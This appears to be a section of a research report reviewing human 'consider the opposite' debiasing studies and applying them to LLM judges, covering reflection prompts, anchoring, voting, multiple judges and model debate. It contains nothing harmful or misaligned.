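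In their second study, they left out the friend and told 31 students that a random mechanism had picked the anchors. The students estimated the chances of two political events after comparing each chance with 20% or 80%. Some first listed three arguments that the event would happen, and others listed three that it wouldn't.

Without arguments, the high anchor produced estimates 0.76 standard deviations above those for the low anchor. Arguments moved the estimates in the direction argued, whichever anchor the students had seen. Students who argued against the high anchor ended up 0.38 standard deviations below those who argued against the low one, reversing the usual order. The groups had only 10 or 11 students, so the size of this reversal is uncertain, but the reversal suggests that the arguments had a separate effect and didn't remove the effect of the anchor.

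Considering the opposite helps only when there is a bias to offset. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that it can distort an accurate judgment if the suspected influence isn't there. The same instruction has nothing to correct when an AI judge's first verdict was sound.

The benefit can also be small. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered their average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75, about a third of a standard deviation, but had no detectable effect on their service rating.

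### Any plausible alternative

People can also consider alternatives other than the opposite. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, returned to the question of whether people who take risks make better firefighters. Their 307 participants read about two firefighters whose test answers were half risky and half cautious, so the cases supported no conclusion. Most participants then imagined that a particular relationship was true and explained it, and some went on to explain a different one. All of them then rated their real opinion from 1 (strongly negative relationship) to 13 (strongly positive), where 7 means no relationship.

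If people who explained two relationships simply gave them equal weight, their opinions should fall midway between those of the two groups who explained only one. The last column shows this prediction.

| Relationships explained | Average opinion | Midpoint of the two single explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.24 | |
| Positive only | 10.12 | |
| Negative only | 5.87 | |
| No relationship only | 8.10 | |
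| Positive and negative | 8.69 or 8.93, depending on order | 8.00 |
| Positive and no relationship | 8.38 or 8.57 | 9.11 |
| Negative and no relationship | 8.24 or 8.46 | 6.99 |

Every pair of explanations brought opinions back close to 8.24, the opinion of people who had explained nothing. People who had argued for a negative relationship and for no relationship didn't end near 7, as they would have if they were averaging. When they justified their opinions, they mentioned relationships they had explained and ones they hadn't about equally often. Hirt and Markman conclude that a second explanation leads people to think of further possibilities by themselves.

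*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) lists greater uncertainty as another possible mechanism. But in the firefighter experiment, people who had explained two relationships were as confident as the others, and their answers didn't move to the middle of the scale.

Of the human trials, this one comes closest to independent reassessment, because the experimenters knew what people would have said without the first explanation, and the second explanation brought them back to that answer. But the participants had only imagined a relationship and had not yet given a verdict, and someone who has already given one may be less likely to change their mind. In a later study in the same paper, the method's effect also depended on how plausible the alternative seemed.

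Siebert and Siebert used the firefighter question to compare writing arguments with reading them. People who wrote a case for the opposite view improved about as much as those who read a warning about belief perseverance, and less than those who read ready-made arguments. People can only retrieve what they know, so a weak effect may mean they knew little contrary evidence.

### When more reasons backfire

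*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) tested whether listing more contrary reasons does more to reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of them learned who had won, and some then listed ways the other side could have won. All of them estimated how likely the outcome would have seemed without knowing the result.

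| What the students knew and wrote | Average probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48.3% |
| Knew the outcome, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Knew the outcome, asked for two alternatives | 54.3% |
| Knew the outcome, asked for ten alternatives | 68.0% |

Knowing the outcome raised students' estimates of its probability by about 10 percentage points, and by almost 20 when they tried to list ten alternatives. Students asked for ten found the task much harder than those asked for two. Sanna and colleagues propose that the students took this difficulty as a sign that the other side had few ways to win. The correlation between how difficult the students found the task and how probable they judged the outcome was 0.78, although a student who already thought the outcome inevitable would also have struggled to list alternatives.

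Two alternatives didn't help much either. The drop from 58.2% to 54.3% could be due to chance, so this experiment is stronger evidence that the method can backfire than that it works.

Koriat and colleagues got their best result by asking people for all the reasons they could find, which seems to contradict this. But they set no quota, and their participants, who gave roughly three reasons per question, divided among four categories, could stop when they ran out. The harm may come from asking for more reasons than people can find, which makes them notice how few they have.

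### Averaging with an opposed estimate

After considering the opposite, a person can keep both estimates and average them. If the first estimate is too high by e1, and e2 is the error of the second (negative if it is too low), the average has an error of (e1 + e2) / 2. This is smaller than e1 when

−3 × e1 < e2 < e1.

Suppose the reference score for a text is 3.0 and a judge first gives it 3.4, so that e1 is 0.4. Averaging the two scores gives a result closer to the reference than the first score if the second score is between 1.8 and 3.4. A second score of 2.2 is twice as far from the reference as the first, but the average is 2.8, which is 0.2 away. If the first score was exactly right, any different second score makes the average worse.

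Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, call this approach dialectical bootstrapping. They asked 101 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events twice. Half received four instructions for the second estimate: assume that the first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate. The others estimated again without these instructions. Averaging a student's two estimates reduced error by 4.1% with the instructions and by 0.3% without them. Averaging a student's estimate with another student's reduced it by 7.1%.

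Of the 50 students who received the instructions, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate. Herzog and Hertwig counted the two groups separately, just as one would separate an AI judge's corrective flips from its corrupting ones.

White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found that the advantage came from how Herzog and Hertwig had measured improvement. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median improvement across events. Students in the control group, who simply estimated again, repeated 20.2% of their dates exactly, while those who received the instructions repeated 0.7%. A repeated date counts as zero improvement, and 29 of the 51 students in the control group had a median of zero.

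White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. On this measure, the average error fell from 130.9 to 125.8 years with the instructions and from 130.5 to 125.4 without them, a drop of 5.1 years in both groups. The instructions had made people change more answers without making the averages more accurate. In a reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) describe the ideal second estimate as one whose error has the opposite sign from the first, but telling people to look for such an estimate doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

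Simply estimating again therefore seems to give the same benefit. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’* attributes the similarity of people's two guesses to anchoring on the first. An operator can prevent this anchoring in an AI judge by removing its first score from the prompt.

### The same request in a prompt

Thomas Hills (2025), in *Could You Be Wrong*, applies considering the opposite to language models. After a model has answered, the user asks, "Could you be wrong?" The model then mentions errors, biases and alternatives that its first answer left out. Hills demonstrates the question on individual examples, but does not count how often it leads a model to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one, and does not compare it with a control prompt of equal length. The examples are good evidence that models can produce counterarguments on request, but they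 don't show whether verdicts improve.

*An Empirical Study of the Anchoring Effect in LLMs* (2025) found that common remedies did not remove anchoring in models, though reasoning reduced it somewhat. But in Infobip's test on one summary, step-by-step analysis made the judge follow the earlier score more closely. Both studies measure how far an anchor moves an answer, but not how many correct verdicts a remedy would make wrong.

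The closest test that reports corrections and new errors separately is by Yang and colleagues, who told Llama3-8B to look for errors in its answers. The model corrected more wrong answers than when it was asked the question again, but it also changed far more right answers to wrong ones. By the earlier formula, the accuracy below which a review helps was about 76% when the question was repeated and 60% when the model was told to look for errors. The comparison prompt only repeated the question, so it didn't control for the extra writing that a search for errors requires.

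Asking a model to search for errors can raise both rates because the model writes reasons against its verdict, and those reasons become part of the text that determines its next verdict. If they include a fact the judge had overlooked, such as the missing condition about a buyer, the new verdict rests on better evidence, as a mechanic's estimate does after the mechanic notices the rust. Some of the corrections in Brown and colleagues' tests came from a check that the judge had skipped earlier.

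The request also suggests that something is wrong, which is probably why GPT-3.5 abandoned correct answers when Liu and colleagues told it to find problems with them. People can draw the same inference, as the car experts may have done. But a person usually knows whether an instruction applies to everyone in an experiment, while an AI judge may be unable to distinguish a routine request from a complaint about its verdict.

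The number of reasons may also affect models differently. Asking people for many reasons backfires when they notice that reasons are hard to find. A language model can write ten fluent objections to almost any verdict, so requiring that many may push it to reverse its verdict needlessly, whereas the students were pushed towards the outcome they already knew. An experimenter could test this by asking a judge for two objections in some runs and ten in others.

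A two-sided prompt given before the verdict can't suggest that the verdict was wrong, because there is no verdict yet. In the creative-writing pipeline, for example, the Judge Agent weighs the arguments for and against a text before it forms its initial judgment.

### Separating a hint from new evidence

An experimenter can test how a consider-the-opposite prompt works by giving the same prompt after verdicts known to be right and verdicts known to be wrong. If the prompt only hints that the verdict should change, it should reverse both kinds about equally often. If it makes the judge look for contrary evidence, it should reverse wrong verdicts more often, because good evidence against them is easier to find.

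A judge is usually less sure of its wrong verdicts, so even a bare hint will overturn more of them than of its right ones. Comparing the odds of a flip is therefore fairer than comparing raw flip rates. By Bayes' rule, a hint of fixed strength multiplies those odds by roughly the same factor whether the verdict is right or wrong. If contrary reasons supply real evidence, they should raise the odds by a larger factor for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

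The table uses invented figures for a judge that is initially 80% accurate. In it, both versions of the consider-the-opposite prompt quadruple the odds of correcting a wrong verdict.

| Effect of the prompt | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Contrary reasons act only as a hint | 50% | 17% | 76% |
| Contrary reasons bring up overlooked evidence | 50% | 5% | 86% |

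An experimenter who reported only corrected errors could not tell the last two rows apart.

Asking Yang and colleagues' model to look for errors, rather than just asking it again, multiplied the odds of correcting a wrong answer by 2.3 and the odds of spoiling a right one by 4.7. This is worse than we would expect if the request acted only as a hint. But many of the questions had more than two possible answers, and a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count as a correction, so the 2.3 is probably too low. When a judge has only two labels to choose from, any change to a wrong verdict corrects it, so a judge is a better subject for this experiment than a model doing mathematics.

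The comparison prompts should also match the main one in length and in the writing they require. One could ask for three reasons against the verdict and another for three reasons in favor of it, as in Koriat and colleagues' second experiment. A third could state that the verdict may be wrong and then ask for three neutral facts about the texts. If the third prompt causes as many flips as the request for contrary reasons, the hint that the verdict may be wrong explains the result.

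A judge's wrong verdicts tend to be on harder items than its right ones. The experimenter can remove this difference by planting the verdict, so that the judge sees the right label for an item in some runs and the wrong label in others. But as discussed earlier, a judge may give up a planted verdict more easily if it would never have reached that verdict itself. Running the experiment with both real and planted verdicts would show whether this matters.

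### Procedures that don't ask for second thoughts

An operator can seek better verdicts without solving this problem. Several procedures produce a second opinion, or a more careful first opinion, without asking the judge to comment on its own verdict.

| Procedure | Calls per item | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection with the first verdict visible | 2 | The second verdict depends on the first |
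| Fresh verdicts from the same judge, with a third to break ties | 2 or 3 | Repeats the judge's systematic errors |
| One verdict each from two different judges | 2, plus a way to settle disagreements | Judges can share errors |
| Both sides argued in one reply before the verdict | 1, with a longer reply | The order of the arguments may matter |
| Separate advocates, then a judge | 3 or more | A persuasive case for the wrong answer |

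Judging again without seeing the first verdict takes slightly less compute than reflection, because the second prompt is shorter. It also removes the bias toward that verdict. In the hidden-answer experiment, Gemma's overconfidence in its first choice disappeared, on average, when it couldn't see that choice and the advice was blank.

If two fresh verdicts agree, a third can't change the majority, so the operator needs it only when they disagree. For an item on which the judge picks A 80% of the time, two verdicts disagree 32% of the time, so a majority of three takes 2.32 calls on average.

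The benefit depends on why the judge makes mistakes. If it is right with probability q on a particular item, a majority of three is right with probability

q² × (3 − 2q).

When a judge has an 80% chance of being right on an item (q = 0.8), voting raises its accuracy to about 90%. At q = 0.4, voting lowers accuracy to about 35%, because the judge is usually wrong and voting makes its usual answer more likely. If half the items are at each level, voting raises overall accuracy only from 60% to 62.4%. Jayarao and colleagues saw a similarly small gain when they combined three quick verdicts. Voting reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias such as always preferring the longer answer.

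A different judge may have different preferences. Herzog and Hertwig's students gained more from another person's estimate than from their own second one, though the data don't firmly establish the difference. Before paying for two model judges, an operator should measure how often they make the same mistake. A pair that shares many errors, such as GPT-4.1 and Infobip's older classifier, provides little independent evidence.

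Scores can be averaged, but two conflicting labels need a third judge or a person to resolve them. The conflicts are also useful, because *Jagged Judges* found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of unstable verdicts. Showing the second judge the first verdict would hide many of these conflicts.

A model can argue both sides and then give a verdict in a single call. Koriat and colleagues found their largest improvement with this arrangement, when people listed every reason for and against both answers before choosing. But when another 44 people wrote just one reason for each answer before choosing, their calibration didn't improve. Thoroughness seems to matter more than order, so a prompt that asks for one sentence on each side may achieve little.

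The evidence that considering the opposite helps AI judges is mostly indirect. Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge was much more accurate when it reasoned before giving its verdict, which took modestly more computation, but it didn't have to argue both sides. Under the evidence-first protocol, labels hardly affected the verdicts, though most verdicts were ties. Ties were reasonable for the closely matched summaries in that test, but requiring the judge to find equally many points for each side could make unequal answers look equal.

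Using separate advocates ensures that each side gets a full case. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. The debaters could quote the story, so much of the gain probably came from evidence the judge couldn't otherwise see. Debate should help less when the judge already has both summaries and the article in its prompt.

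Whichever form the operator uses, one side has to come first, and a judge may favor it for that reason. Running each item twice with the order reversed doubles the computation but reveals this bias. If the judge picks summary B only when the case for B comes first, the verdict depends on the order of the arguments, and a person should read the article.
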